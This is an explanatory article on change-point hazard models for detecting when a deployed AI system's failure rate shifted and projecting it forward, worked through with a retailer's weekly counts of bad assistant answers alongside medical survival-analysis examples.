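# Change-point hazard models for monitoring deployed AI systems and projecting their failure rates

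## What is a change-point hazard model, and what would it measure in a deployed AI system?

A change-point hazard model is a statistical model of when failures happen, in which the failure rate can shift at one or more unknown times. Fitting the model estimates those times and the rates before and after each one. The model belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death, relapse or breakdown. In *cpsurvsim*, a paper on software for simulating data from these models, Hochheimer and Sabo (2022) name cancer mortality and disease progression among their uses. They justify the models by arguing that a constant failure rate is often an unreasonable assumption over long periods.

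Operators of AI systems can face the same difficulty. Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and its staff log about 200 bad answers a week. Some time in spring the weekly count starts to rise unevenly, and by June it is near 300. The retailer wants to know when the rise began, how large it is and what to expect over the next year.

That request involves three separate tasks: detection, estimation and extrapolation. Detection determines whether the rate has changed, preferably while the system is still running. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a detector as a running statistic that triggers an alarm when it first crosses a threshold, with the height of the threshold controlling how often false alarms occur. Estimation uses the past record to find when the rate shifted and what it became. Extrapolation projects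 the new rate beyond the last observation. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. An alarm in week 30 does not show whether the rise began in week 28 or week 18, and even an exact date does not show whether the new rate will last.

Change-point hazard models are used mainly for estimation and extrapolation. In medicine, health agencies need them to judge a drug's lifetime costs and benefits from a few years of trial data. Cooney and White (2023), in *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models*, pooled two cancer trials that compared the drug interferon with observation alone, and estimated when the drug's benefit faded. Their median estimate was 1.19 years after the start, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and data) of 0.73 to 1.90 years. Before that point,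 the hazard ratio, which is the failure rate on the drug divided by the rate without it, was 0.63. Afterwards it was 1.07, which is compatible with no benefit. The interval was fourteen months wide even though some patients had been in the trials for up to ten years. The model's forecast includes that uncertainty, which an analyst who picked the date by eye would have left out.

### The basic quantities

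The hazard is the rate at which failures occur at a given moment among units that have not yet failed. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the rate at one instant and may differ at the next. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit has not failed by time t. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from the start to time t. Either function can be calculated from the other, since S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

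If 1,000 installations of an AI system have a constant hazard of 0.02 per week, about 20 fail in the first week. After about 35 weeks, 500 are left and about 10 fail each week, so the weekly count has halved although the hazard is unchanged. Over a year the cumulative hazard reaches 0.02 × 52 = 1.04, and exp(−1.04) is about 0.35, so about 35% of the installations survive. An installation that has run for 40 weeks is as likely to fail in the next week as a new one, because a constant hazard does not depend on age.

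A change-point is a time at which the process that generates the failures changes. The simplest version of the model, the piecewise exponential, has a constant hazard between change-points and a jump at each. With one change-point at time τ, the hazard is θ₁ before τ and θ₂ after it, and for any later time t

H(t) = θ₁τ + θ₂(t − τ).

If the hazard in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.05 after week 20, the cumulative hazard at one year becomes 0.02 × 20 + 0.05 × 32 = 2.0, and one-year survival falls from 35% to about 14%. The cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, suggest reading it as the number of events each individual could expect if the event were repeatable.

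Most records also include units that had not failed when observation ended. These units are right-censored, meaning that their failure time is known only to be later than the last observation. Clark and colleagues show why such units need careful handling, using a lung cancer trial of 164 patients. In the trial, 81% of patients given radiotherapy alone relapsed, compared with 69% of those also given chemotherapy, but these percentages ignore how long each patient stayed well. The Kaplan–Meier method, a common way to estimate a survival curve, follows patients who relapsed up to the day of relapse and the others up to their last day of contact. It gives median relapse-free times of 232 days for radiotherapy alone and 402 days with chemotherapy, a much clearer difference. The standard methods assume that units lost to observation are no more likely to fail than those that remain, which can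 easily be untrue of the units in AI logs.

Censored units, which have not failed by the end of observation, add less information than one might expect from how many there are. According to NIST, precision depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so 5 failures among 10 units give a more precise estimate than 2 among 1,000. An operator who sees two failures in about a million sessions can tell that the failure rate is low but has almost no way to tell when it changed.

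### From patients to AI systems

| In a medical study | In a deployed AI system | What the analyst has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | An endpoint (an address to which software sends requests), a session or an installation | Which of these counts as one unit |
| Diagnosis or entry into the trial | Launch, first request or start of a session | Where the clock starts |
| Death or relapse | A defined failure | Who defines it, and who checks |
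| End of follow-up | End of logging | Why the logging ended |
| Treatment | A model or system update | Whether any units went without it |

Failure is the hardest row of the table to define. Clark and colleagues prefer death from any cause to death from one disease as an endpoint because it is hard to misclassify, but AI logs contain no event that clear. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, written at Bell Laboratories around 1980, Musa defined a software failure as an unacceptable departure from proper operation and let the customer decide what was unacceptable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a system that declines to answer for lack of support as a success. Two operators with identical logs could therefore report different hazards. An operator who tightens the definition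 partway through monitoring will also find a change-point at that date, even if the system itself has not changed.

The analogy between a treatment and an update is looser than the table suggests. A trial withholds the treatment from some patients, but an update often reaches every user on the same day. The only comparison left is then between before and after the update, and it includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

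### Does a failure end the observation?

An assistant that gives a bad answer goes on to the next question and may fail again within the hour, whereas a patient can die only once. NIST applies hazard rates only to first failures in a population whose failed members leave for good. A system that returns to service after each failure has a "rate of occurrence of failures" instead. The retailer's log records repeated failures of this second kind.

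In a deployed AI system, the failure rate is still constant between change-points, and the analyst estimates it as failures divided by exposure, the amount of operation over which they occurred. Survival instead becomes the chance of getting through a further stretch of operation without a failure. At 2 failures per 100 requests, if failures are independent, the chance of 100 requests in a row without a failure is about 13%.

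The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. AI failures can arrive in clusters, as when one outdated document produces the same wrong answer for a hundred customers. *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events*, a simulation study from medicine, recommends modelling event counts when events are frequent and one does not affect the next, and modelling the gaps between events when they are rare and the next one is of interest. Clustering can also change the conclusions drawn from a trend. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, the occasions on which a self-driving car under test leaves autonomous mode, and found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. When they assumed independence, Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly (a slope of −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011). Allowing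 for the extra variation raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Sometimes the analyst can choose whether to treat a failure as terminal or recurrent. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested language models in conversations where a user repeatedly pressed them to abandon a correct answer, and treated the first wrong answer as the end. That suits a study of how long a model holds out, but it discards information about whether the model recovers. Records can also contain both kinds of event. A customer may tolerate several bad answers and then cancel, a terminal event that prevents any further failures from being observed. *Random survival forests for the analysis of recurrent events for right-censored data* warns that censoring is no longer uninformative in such cases. Here, the customers who cancel may be the ones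 the assistant served worst.

### Which clock?

The retailer's count rose from 200 bad answers a week to 300. If weekly requests rose over the same months from 10,000 to 15,000, the number of failures per week rose by half while the failure rate per request stayed at 2%. Musa drew the same distinction for ordinary software, where early models treated failures as a function of calendar time although the stress on a program depends on how long it spends executing.

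Data on self-driving cars show how much the choice matters. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses two years of disengagements from four companies testing in California. Waymo had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, and Zoox had 58 in fewer than 100,000. Waymo's count was nearly four times higher, but Zoox's rate was seven times higher, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083. The paper's model uses both date and mileage, with the date as the time axis, along which the rate may rise or fall, and the miles driven as exposure. For the retailer, the equivalent is failures per request, plotted by week.

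The model should include calendar time because updates and outages happen on particular dates. If time is measured only from each installation, an update on 3 March may fall in week 2 for one customer and week 60 for another, so a sharp change in the failure rate looks gradual. Trials largely avoid this problem because treatment usually begins when the patient's clock starts. Using only calendar time can also hide a pattern, since a weakness that appears only after the fifth turn of a conversation will not show up as a jump on any date. If failures can recur, the modeller must also decide whether to keep measuring time from entry or reset it to zero after each event. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* describes both options for medical data. Resetting makes sense for an agent that restarts from a clean state after every crash, but much less for one that keeps its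 memory.

Within a single conversation or task, steps are the natural unit of time. Li and colleagues count turns, and treat a conversation that is still correct after eight turns as right-censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an agent's steps until it makes a "claim", which ends its episode, and censors agents that reach step 20 without making one. When time is counted in steps, the hazard is the probability of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones. The probability of surviving a series of steps is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, given survival up to that point.

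A hazard model can use task length as its measure of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a human needs for them and found that a constant hazard per human minute fitted agents' results reasonably well. An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one hour, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks about 20 minutes long. Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

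*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves alone cannot establish this. If half the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.01 per minute and the other half 0.10, the average hazard among surviving attempts starts at 0.055 and drops to about 0.023 by minute 20, simply because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Treating task length as elapsed time is a deeper problem. Each task appears in the data at only one length, so this assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao's four experiments on two open models contradicted that assumption. When asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the steps that both versions shared. A change-point at "minute 40" of task length would therefore be hard to interpret.

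For reward models, which score AI outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, another possible clock is the amount of optimisation, meaning how hard a training or selection process has pushed outputs towards higher scores. This clock does not advance when nobody is optimising against the reward model, however many requests users send.

### The model or the system around it?

Suppose the retailer resolves these questions and finds a real shift in failures per request in mid-April. The supplier may have replaced the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but the cause could also lie outside the model, because the log records the behaviour of the whole system. Xie lists other places where drift can start: the prompts users send, the retrieval system that fetches documents, the tools, the feedback from users and the policy on what to refuse. Pan and colleagues give the example of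 a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, so the outcome is wrong although no single component seems to have failed. An outdated document like this can produce the same jump in a weekly failure count as a worse model.

Timing alone often cannot separate them. If the credible interval for the change-point runs from 5 to 25 April, and in those three weeks the supplier updated the model and the retailer replaced its product catalogue, either event could explain the change. Pan and colleagues therefore want each failure record to include the model version, document collection, tools and memory policy in use at the time. They also list errors on sentinel cases, a fixed set of test inputs, among the signals of drift. Because those inputs never change, a rise in errors on them cannot be due to a change in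 what users ask. Running the same inputs through the model alone, with retrieval and tools switched off, can help to show whether the model has changed.

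## How does the model estimate when the failure rate shifted?

Suppose the retailer's staff check 100 of the assistant's answers about refunds every week, and over ten weeks they find 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6 and 5 bad answers. The weekly average rises from 1.8 in the first six weeks to 5 in the last four. This suggests a change, but small counts vary a good deal by chance, and anyone who searches ten numbers for the best place to split them will find some place where the two sides differ. The model therefore has to estimate the probability of each possible change date and the probability that nothing changed.

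### The likelihood with one change-point

The likelihood is the probability of the observed record as a function of the unknown quantities, which here are the failure rates θ₁ and θ₂ and the change-point τ. A unit that fails at time t contributes a factor of h(t) × S(t), and a unit censored at t contributes a factor of S(t). Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), each unit adds −H(t) to the log-likelihood, plus log h(t) if it failed.

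With one change-point, H(t) splits at τ, and adding up all the units gives

log L = d₁ log θ₁ − θ₁E₁ + d₂ log θ₂ − θ₂E₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of failures before and after τ, and E₁ and E₂ are the total exposures. Censored units enter only through the exposure. Cooney and White illustrate the bookkeeping with five invented patients, followed for 0.08, 0.14, 1.44, 2.11 and 3.32 years, of whom the first and fourth died. For a change-point at one year, they split each of the three longer records in two. The first year then contains one death in 3.22 patient-years, and the later period one death in 3.87. For any fixed τ, the rates that maximise the likelihood are d₁/E₁ and d₂/E₂, which here are 0.31 and 0.26 deaths per year.

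Counts of repeated failures lead to the same formula. If failures occur independently at rate θ over an exposure E, their number d follows a Poisson distribution, and the log of its probability is

d log θ − θE + d log E − log d!.

The last two terms do not contain θ, so the Poisson and survival models give identical estimates of the rates. This is why the piecewise exponential model with covariates is often called Poisson regression, as Rosenbaum, Beyersmann and Vogt (2024) point out in *Piecewise constant hazard estimation with the fused lasso*. It is also why the method works for the retailer's repeated failures.

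Using the equivalence can give the wrong date when τ is unknown, because the terms d log E − log d!, which do not depend on θ, do depend on where the analyst divides the record. The error arises when the analyst pools the weeks into one total before each candidate date and one after it, then compares the Poisson probabilities of those totals at their best-fitting rates. In the ten-week record, pooling moves the best date from week 6 to week 1, because the Poisson probability at the best-fitting rate is higher for a small total than for a large one. Keeping the ten weekly counts separate avoids this, since the extra terms are then the same for every candidate date and cancel.

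The model fits best with a change after week 6, from 11/6 = 1.83 failures a week to 20/4 = 5. The record is about 44 times as probable under this fit as under the best constant rate, 3.1 a week. That ratio overstates the evidence for a change, because the date and both rates were chosen to fit the record, while the constant-rate model has only one rate to choose.

### Weibull segments, covariates and a prior on the date

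Cooney and White generalise the likelihood so that the hazard can rise or fall within a segment and can differ between units:

log L = Σᵢ [vᵢ log hᵢ(tᵢ) − Hᵢ(tᵢ)].

Here vᵢ is 1 if unit i failed and 0 if its record was censored, and Hᵢ(tᵢ) is the cumulative hazard summed over the segments the unit passed through. Within a segment, the hazard has the Weibull form h(t) = a·m·t^(a−1), where m is the scale and a is the shape. The scale sets the level of the hazard. The hazard rises with time if a is above 1, falls if a is below 1, and is constant if a = 1.

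Covariates enter through the scale, m = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + …), with separate coefficients β for each segment. If x₁ marks the treated patients, exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio in that segment. Fixing β₁ at zero after the change-point ends the benefit of treatment there, while fixing it at zero before the change-point delays the benefit until then. An operator who gave an update to only some customers could use the second version to estimate how long the update took to have an effect.

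The paper is ambiguous about whether time restarts at each change-point in a Weibull model. Its printed formula calculates the cumulative hazard using time since the last change-point, as if every unit were new again at that moment, but defines the hazard as a function of total time. The sample code in its appendix uses total time throughout. The two approaches agree when the hazard is constant. With a shape of 2, the hazard falls to zero at each change-point and climbs again if time restarts, whereas ageing continues if it doesn't. An operator has to choose between them, as with the clock for repeated failures.

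A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, the probabilities assigned to the unknowns before seeing the data. For k change-points, Cooney and White describe drawing random times across the observation period, sorting them and keeping every second one. They write that there are 2k random times, but their formula corresponds to 2k + 1. With one change-point, the formula gives the middle of three random times, which has density 6τ(T − τ)/T³ at time τ in a record of length T. This prior makes change-points less likely near the ends of the record or close together. The sample code uses a flat prior instead.

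Letting the hazard vary within segments can make the change-point harder to locate, because a gradual change in the hazard can look much like a jump. Hochheimer and Sabo simulated records on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted how often the estimated change-point came within 5 points of the true one. With constant hazards and 50 units, fewer than a third of the estimates were that close in some settings, and accuracy generally improved with larger samples. With Weibull hazards, accuracy was sometimes very low even with 500 units, probably because the fitting procedure often underestimated the shape parameter.

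### Why the usual test fails

The log-likelihood of a change-point model is a sawtooth function of the change time τ, so software can't find its maximum by looking for where the slope reaches zero, as it does with the smooth log-likelihoods of most statistical models. Suppose the failure rate rises from θ₁ to θ₂ at τ, and hold both rates fixed. As τ moves later through a period without failures, the log-likelihood rises steadily because more failure-free time falls in the low-rate segment. When τ passes a failure, that failure also moves into the low-rate segment, and the log-likelihood immediately drops by log(θ₂/θ₁).

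*PWEXP* (2024), a paper on software for predicting events in clinical trials, shows that the slope of the likelihood is never zero between observed times. The maximum must therefore be at an observed time, and the safe method is to try them all. With several change-points, the number of combinations grows quickly, so the package either searches a random subset or first fits straight lines to the logarithm of the survival curve and searches near the joints. Grouping time also reduces the number of candidates. *Modeling AIDS survival after initiation of antiretroviral treatment by Weibull models* considered only whole months in the first 18 months of treatment. The best pair of change-points was at 3 and 10 months, separating an early period of high risk, an intermediate period and a stable one.

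The likelihood can also grow without limit. If the record ends with a failure and the change-point τ approaches that failure time from below, the final segment contains one failure and almost no exposure, so its estimated rate d₂/E₂ goes to infinity. Analysts therefore have to exclude change-points at the very end of the record.

A deeper difficulty arises when the failure rate never changed. If θ₁ = θ₂ = θ, the log-likelihood reduces to d log θ − θE, where d and E are now the totals for the whole record. Since τ no longer appears, every date fits equally well. The standard likelihood-ratio test doubles the gain in log-likelihood from the larger model and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters. The theory behind that comparison requires every parameter to have a definite value when the simpler model is true, but τ has none.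 *Inference for changepoint survival models* (2016), which studies covariate effects that change at an unknown time, starts from Davies's 1977 work on this kind of problem.

The p-value for the ten weeks of data depends heavily on the choice of reference distribution. The doubled gain is 7.57. An analyst who counts two extra parameters (a second rate and a date) and uses the standard chi-squared distribution gets a p-value of 0.023. If the retailer had named week 6 before looking at the data, the second rate would be the only extra parameter, and the p-value would be about 0.006. But the retailer searched nine possible dates. Multiplying 0.006 by nine, a crude and cautious correction, gives about 0.05.

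### From one change-point to several

Statisticians disagreed for years about the critical values for this test. According to Goodman, Li and Tiwari (2006), in *Survival Analysis with Change Point Hazard Functions*, Matthews and Farewell recognised in 1982 that the standard theory did not apply, but found that the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom matched their simulations quite well, even with censored data. In 1988 Worsley calculated the exact distribution and obtained much larger critical values, which did not appear to approach a finite limit as the sample grew. This is to be expected because the test searches over possible change points, and a longer record contains more of them, including some near the ends, where a handful of failures can produce an extreme ratio.

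In 1986, Yao showed that, under certain conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change-point converges on the true date as data accumulate, and the estimates of the rates and of the date are independent of each other. In 1991, Loader used the likelihood ratio for inference about a single change. Both approaches assume that a change-point exists or test for one, but neither addresses how many there are.

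Goodman, Li and Tiwari (2010), in *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Piecewise Constant Hazard Functions*, used Yao's independence result to avoid the disputed ratio. They find the best date for a change, treat it as known, and test whether the failure rates before and after it differ. To do this, they divide the squared difference between the two estimated rates by the variance of that difference, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the difference is significant, they test for a second change, and continue until they find no further change. They halve the significance level for each new test, for example from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, to make needless change-points less likely.

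In simulations with 500 units, the procedure found two true changes at least 90% of the time when the rates differed by more than 0.2, the changes were more than 1.5 time units apart and censoring was below 30%. Heavier censoring made the estimates less reliable. In one setting with half the records censored, the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rates contained the true values only 56% and 51% of the time. For 378,095 American men with prostate cancer, the procedure estimated that the annual death rate fell from 33.4 to 24.9 per 1,000 at three years after diagnosis, and to 21.6 at 5.4 years. That analysis used 75,343 deaths, far more failures than most operators will log for one kind of error.

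On the ten-week record, this test gives a p-value of 0.011, and any correction for the search would make it larger. A test that treats a searched-for date as known should produce too many false positives, but in the 2006 simulations Goodman and colleagues found a false-positive rate close to 5% when nothing had changed. This may be because their optimiser starts from dates the user supplies. *PWEXP* warns that the optimiser's results depend heavily on those dates, so it may often have missed the most extreme split. If so, an exhaustive search would produce more false positives than the simulations suggest.

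### Averaging over the rates

The Bayesian approach does not need the reference distribution that the tests above lack, because it averages rather than maximises. It computes the probability of the record given a change at each possible date, averaged over all the rates that the prior allows, and compares this with the same average for a constant rate.

For Poisson counts the average has an exact formula if the prior on each rate is a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions on positive numbers. Wyse and Friel (2010), in *Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints*, derive it. With a Gamma(ρ, λ) prior, which has mean ρ/λ, a segment of n weeks containing S failures has the average likelihood

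λ^ρ / Γ(ρ) × Γ(S + ρ) / (n + λ)^(S + ρ),

apart from a factor that is the same for every way of cutting the record. The function Γ extends the factorial, so that Γ(S + 1) = S!. With a Gamma(1,1) prior the expression becomes S!/(n + 1)^(S + 1). The rates have dropped out and only the date remains.

If the rate changed after week 6, the first segment has 11 failures in six weeks and contributes 11!/7¹², and the second has 20 failures in four weeks and contributes 20!/5²¹. Their product is 14.71. A constant rate, with 31 failures in ten weeks, gives 31!/11³² = 3.89. The record is therefore 14.71/3.89 = 3.78 times as probable under a change at exactly this date as under a constant rate. The same calculation for every date gives the following.

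| Change after week | Failures before | Failures after | Odds against no change | Posterior probability of this date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 29 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 28 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 0.58 | 6% |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 5 | 9 | 22 | 2.19 | 21% |
| 6 | 11 | 20 | 3.78 | 36% |
| 7 | 16 | 15 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 8 | 20 | 11 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 9 | 26 | 5 | 0.19 | 2% |

The last column is the posterior distribution of the change time, assuming exactly one change and equal prior probability for all nine dates. Each entry is that date's odds divided by the sum of all nine odds. Weeks 5 and 6 together have 57% of the probability. Week 2 comes third because it had only one failure, so a cut there leaves a low rate of 1.5 before it.

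The odds for a change at some unknown date are the average of the nine odds, 1.16 to 1. If the retailer thought beforehand that a change was as likely as not, the record should raise its probability only from 50% to 54%, even though the same record gave a p-value of 0.011 in one test.

### How much the prior matters

The prior is part of the reason. Gamma(1,1) has a mean of one failure a week and gives less than a 1% chance to rates above 5, the range that the later weeks fall in. A retailer who expected about three failures a week might choose Gamma(3,1), which has a mean of 3 and gives rates above 5 a chance of about 12%. One who wanted to appear neutral might choose a very spread-out prior such as Gamma(1, 0.01), which has a mean of 100. The last row below uses Gamma(1,1) again but replaces the uniform prior on the date with the prior that favours the middle of the record, in the version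 for whole weeks that Wyse and Friel give.

| Prior on each rate | Prior on the date | Odds for a change | After week 6 | After week 5 | After week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1,1) | Uniform | 1.16 | 36% | 21% | 12% |
| Gamma(3,1) | Uniform | 3.44 | 41% | 19% | 5% |
| Gamma(1, 0.01) | Uniform | 0.29 | 45% | 16% | 3% |
| Gamma(1,1) | Favours the middle | 1.54 | 44% | 27% | 7% |

Depending on the prior, the same ten numbers give odds from more than 3 to 1 in favour of a change to more than 3 to 1 against it. The apparently neutral prior counts most heavily against a change because it spreads its probability over rates of dozens or hundreds a week, leaving very little for any particular low rate. The change model has two rates, so this penalty applies twice. The estimated date varies far less with the prior. Week 6 is the most probable under all four, and weeks 5 and 6 together hold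 between 57% and 71% of the probability. Operators with this record can say roughly when a change happened, if there was one, but their conclusion about whether one happened depends largely on what they believed beforehand.

The unit of measurement can cause the same trouble without anyone noticing. A prior that suits failures per year means something quite different when applied to failures per day. *Overview of PiecewiseChangepoint package*, the documentation for Cooney's software, warns that model comparisons of this kind are sensitive to the prior on the rates. The package rescales the prior to the time unit and gives the prior's own rate parameter a distribution, so that the data can help to set it. An operator moving from failures per 100 requests to failures per million would also need to rescale the prior.

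### When the posterior for the date is flat

The posterior probabilities of the dates add up to 100% even if nothing changed, so there will always be a most probable date. A wide spread of probability across the dates is a sign that no change occurred. Cooney and White recommend checking the posterior for the change-point and treating a relatively flat one as a sign that the data contain little information about it.

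*A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) turns this into a rule for detecting a change. The rule uses a credible set, the smallest set of dates that together hold, say, 95% of the posterior probability. When nothing has changed, that set covers a large share of the record. An earlier rule counted a change as detected whenever the set covered no more than half of the record, which could produce too many false positives. The paper's rule requires the set to be smaller than a threshold that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the record's length. For ten weeks, the logarithm is 2.3. The 95% set in the first table contains eight of the nine possible dates, far too many for either rule to detect a change in the retailer's record.

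Comparing the posterior with the prior shows whether the data contain information about when the failure rate shifted. If the prior favours the middle of the record, data with no information produce a posterior that peaks there too, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a shift.

A narrow posterior can mislead as well, because its width depends on the form of the model. Cooney and White analysed a melanoma trial in which earlier analysts had judged by eye that the benefit of the drug vemurafenib ended after three months. With constant hazards, the posterior for the change-point was tightly concentrated around four months, but with Weibull hazards it was much more diffuse. The two models fitted almost equally well, with scores of 2306.9 and 2308.6 (lower is better). The apparent precision therefore came largely from assuming that the hazard was constant before and after the change.

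### How many change-points?

A spreadsheet can cover every possibility for a single change among nine candidate dates. But Wyse and Friel calculate that a record of 200 observations with up to five change-points allows about 2.5 billion arrangements, so they sample the arrangements instead of listing them. The sampler repeatedly proposes to add, delete or move a change-point, and accepts or rejects each proposal based on how it changes the averaged likelihood and the prior. After many steps, the share of steps spent on arrangements with two change-points estimates the posterior probability that there were two.

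Averaging over the rates keeps this calculation simple. Otherwise, each added change-point would bring a new rate, and the sampler would have to propose a value for it and correct for that proposal. With the rates averaged out, adding a change-point only splits one segment in two, so the calculation needs just three likelihoods, one for the original segment and one for each new segment. Suppose the sampler starts with no change-point in the ten-week record, zero and one change-points are equally likely beforehand, and deletions are proposed half the time. The sampler always accepts a proposal to add a change after week 6, and accepts one after week 9 about 10% of the time. *Change-point Detection for Piecewise Exponential Models* (Cooney, 2021) applies the same idea to censored survival times.

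Even favourable data leave some doubt about the number of change-points. In a simulated example from the package documentation, the hazard of 300 units falls to a third of its initial level at 12 months. The posterior probability is 81% for one change-point, 17% for two and less than 0.1% for none. The median estimate of when the hazard changed is 11.9 months. *The Multivariate Bernoulli detector* (2023), a method for failures of several types in discrete time, gave a 17% probability of at least one change-point in a simulation that had none.

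The estimated number of changes also depends on how probable the prior makes them. Wyse and Friel looked for shifts in the golfer Tiger Woods's rate of winning tournaments from 1996 to 2001. When they fixed the prior probability of a change at each tournament, the most probable number of changes varied strongly with that value. When they let the data inform the probability, two changes were most likely, but up to five had fairly strong support. Likewise, if an operator gives a monitoring tool a prior that favours frequent changes, the tool is likely to report frequent changes.

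Analysts who prefer not to use priors can fit models with zero, one, two or more change-points and compare them by a score that rewards fit and penalizes each added parameter. *PWEXP* offers two common scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), as well as cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. On the ten-week record, one change scores better than none by 3.6 points on AIC and by 3.0 on BIC, counting ten observations. Both criteria penalize the date of the change as an ordinary parameter, which is probably too lenient because the date was found by searching.

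The candidate models should always include one with no change-point. *Extending Beyond Bagust and Beale* (2023) identified six British drug appraisals that had considered a method in which the analyst picks by hand the time after which the hazard is constant. In two of the six, the best-fitting model had no change-point.

The last change-point deserves the most scrutiny because the model projects future failures from the rate after it. Few units remain under observation late in a study, so a couple of failures close together can look like a sharp rise in the hazard. By default, *PWEXP* requires at least five failures in the final segment, and users can raise that minimum or rule out change-points after a chosen time. In the retailer's record, a change after week 9 would just meet the default, with five failures in a single week.

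## How does it project the failure rate after the shift?

The simplest projection carries the last estimated rate forward past the end of the record. If there are k change-points, at times τ₁ to τₖ, and the rate after the last one is θₖ₊₁, the survival function at any later time t is

S(t) = exp{−[θ₁τ₁ + θ₂(τ₂ − τ₁) + … + θₖ₊₁(t − τₖ)]}.

*Stable Survival Extrapolation via Transfer Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent form, the product of the chances of surviving each interval. If a unit is still running at time c, after the last change-point, the earlier intervals no longer affect its chance of lasting until t, which is exp(−θₖ₊₁(t − c)). Among the installations whose weekly hazard rose from 0.02 to 0.05 after week 20, one still running at week 52 has a 27% chance of running for another 26 weeks, compared with 59% at the old rate.

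An error in the last rate therefore affects the projection more as the forecast gets longer. In the simulated example from the *Overview of PiecewiseChangepoint package*, observation stops at 24 months. The median estimates are 0.059 failures per unit per month before the change and 0.027 after it. With these estimates, the formula projects that 14% of units survive to 60 months, whereas the rates used to simulate the data give 17%. The whole difference comes from the second rate, whose true value was 0.021.

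### Averaging over everything the analyst does not know

The formula needs exact dates and rates, but a Bayesian analysis produces thousands of draws from the posterior distribution. Each draw is one complete set of possible values: a number of change-points, a date for each and a rate for each segment. The analyst uses the formula to compute a survival curve for each draw. The projection at each future time is the average of the curves at that time, and their spread gives the credible interval. More probable values appear in more draws, so they get more weight in the average.

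Cooney's package uses all the draws by default, so the projection also averages over the number of change-points. A user can restrict the projection to draws with one change-point, but that leaves out the possibility that there were more.

A survival projection should average the survival curves, not the hazard rates. If a weekly hazard is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08, survival at 50 weeks is either 37% or 2%, which averages to 19%. Using the average hazard, 0.05, would give only 8%. The expected number of repeated failures is proportional to the rate, so it can be calculated by multiplying the average rate by the planned exposure.

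### The retailer's next ten weeks

If the retailer's rate changed after week 6, the most probable date, staff have found 20 bad answers in the four weeks since, or 5 a week. If they keep checking 100 answers a week and the rate stays the same, they should expect to find 50 more bad answers in the next ten weeks.

The Gamma(1,1) prior lowers that figure by, in effect, adding one failure and one week to the segment. The posterior mean is then (20 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 4.2 failures a week, and the forecast is 42. The same calculation for the other dates gives the following:

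| Change after week | Posterior probability | Raw weekly rate afterwards | Posterior mean rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.22 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.50 | 3.22 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6% | 3.57 | 3.25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 7% | 3.83 | 3.43 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 21% | 4.40 | 3.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 36% | 5.00 | 4.20 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 7% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4% | 5.50 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 2% | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.22 |

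Weighting each posterior mean by the probability of its change date gives 3.8 failures a week, or 38 in ten weeks. This assumes that a change took place. If none did, a single rate is estimated from all ten weeks, (31 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 2.9 a week, or 29 failures in ten weeks. With equal prior odds, the record raised the probability of a change only to 54%, so the final forecast is 0.54 × 38 + 0.46 × 29, or about 34 failures.

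Averaging over change dates lowers the forecast because week 6 gives the highest posterior mean rate. Earlier dates add quiet weeks to the last segment, and later dates leave so few weeks in it that the prior has more influence. If the weekly counts had fallen instead, averaging would typically have raised the forecast.

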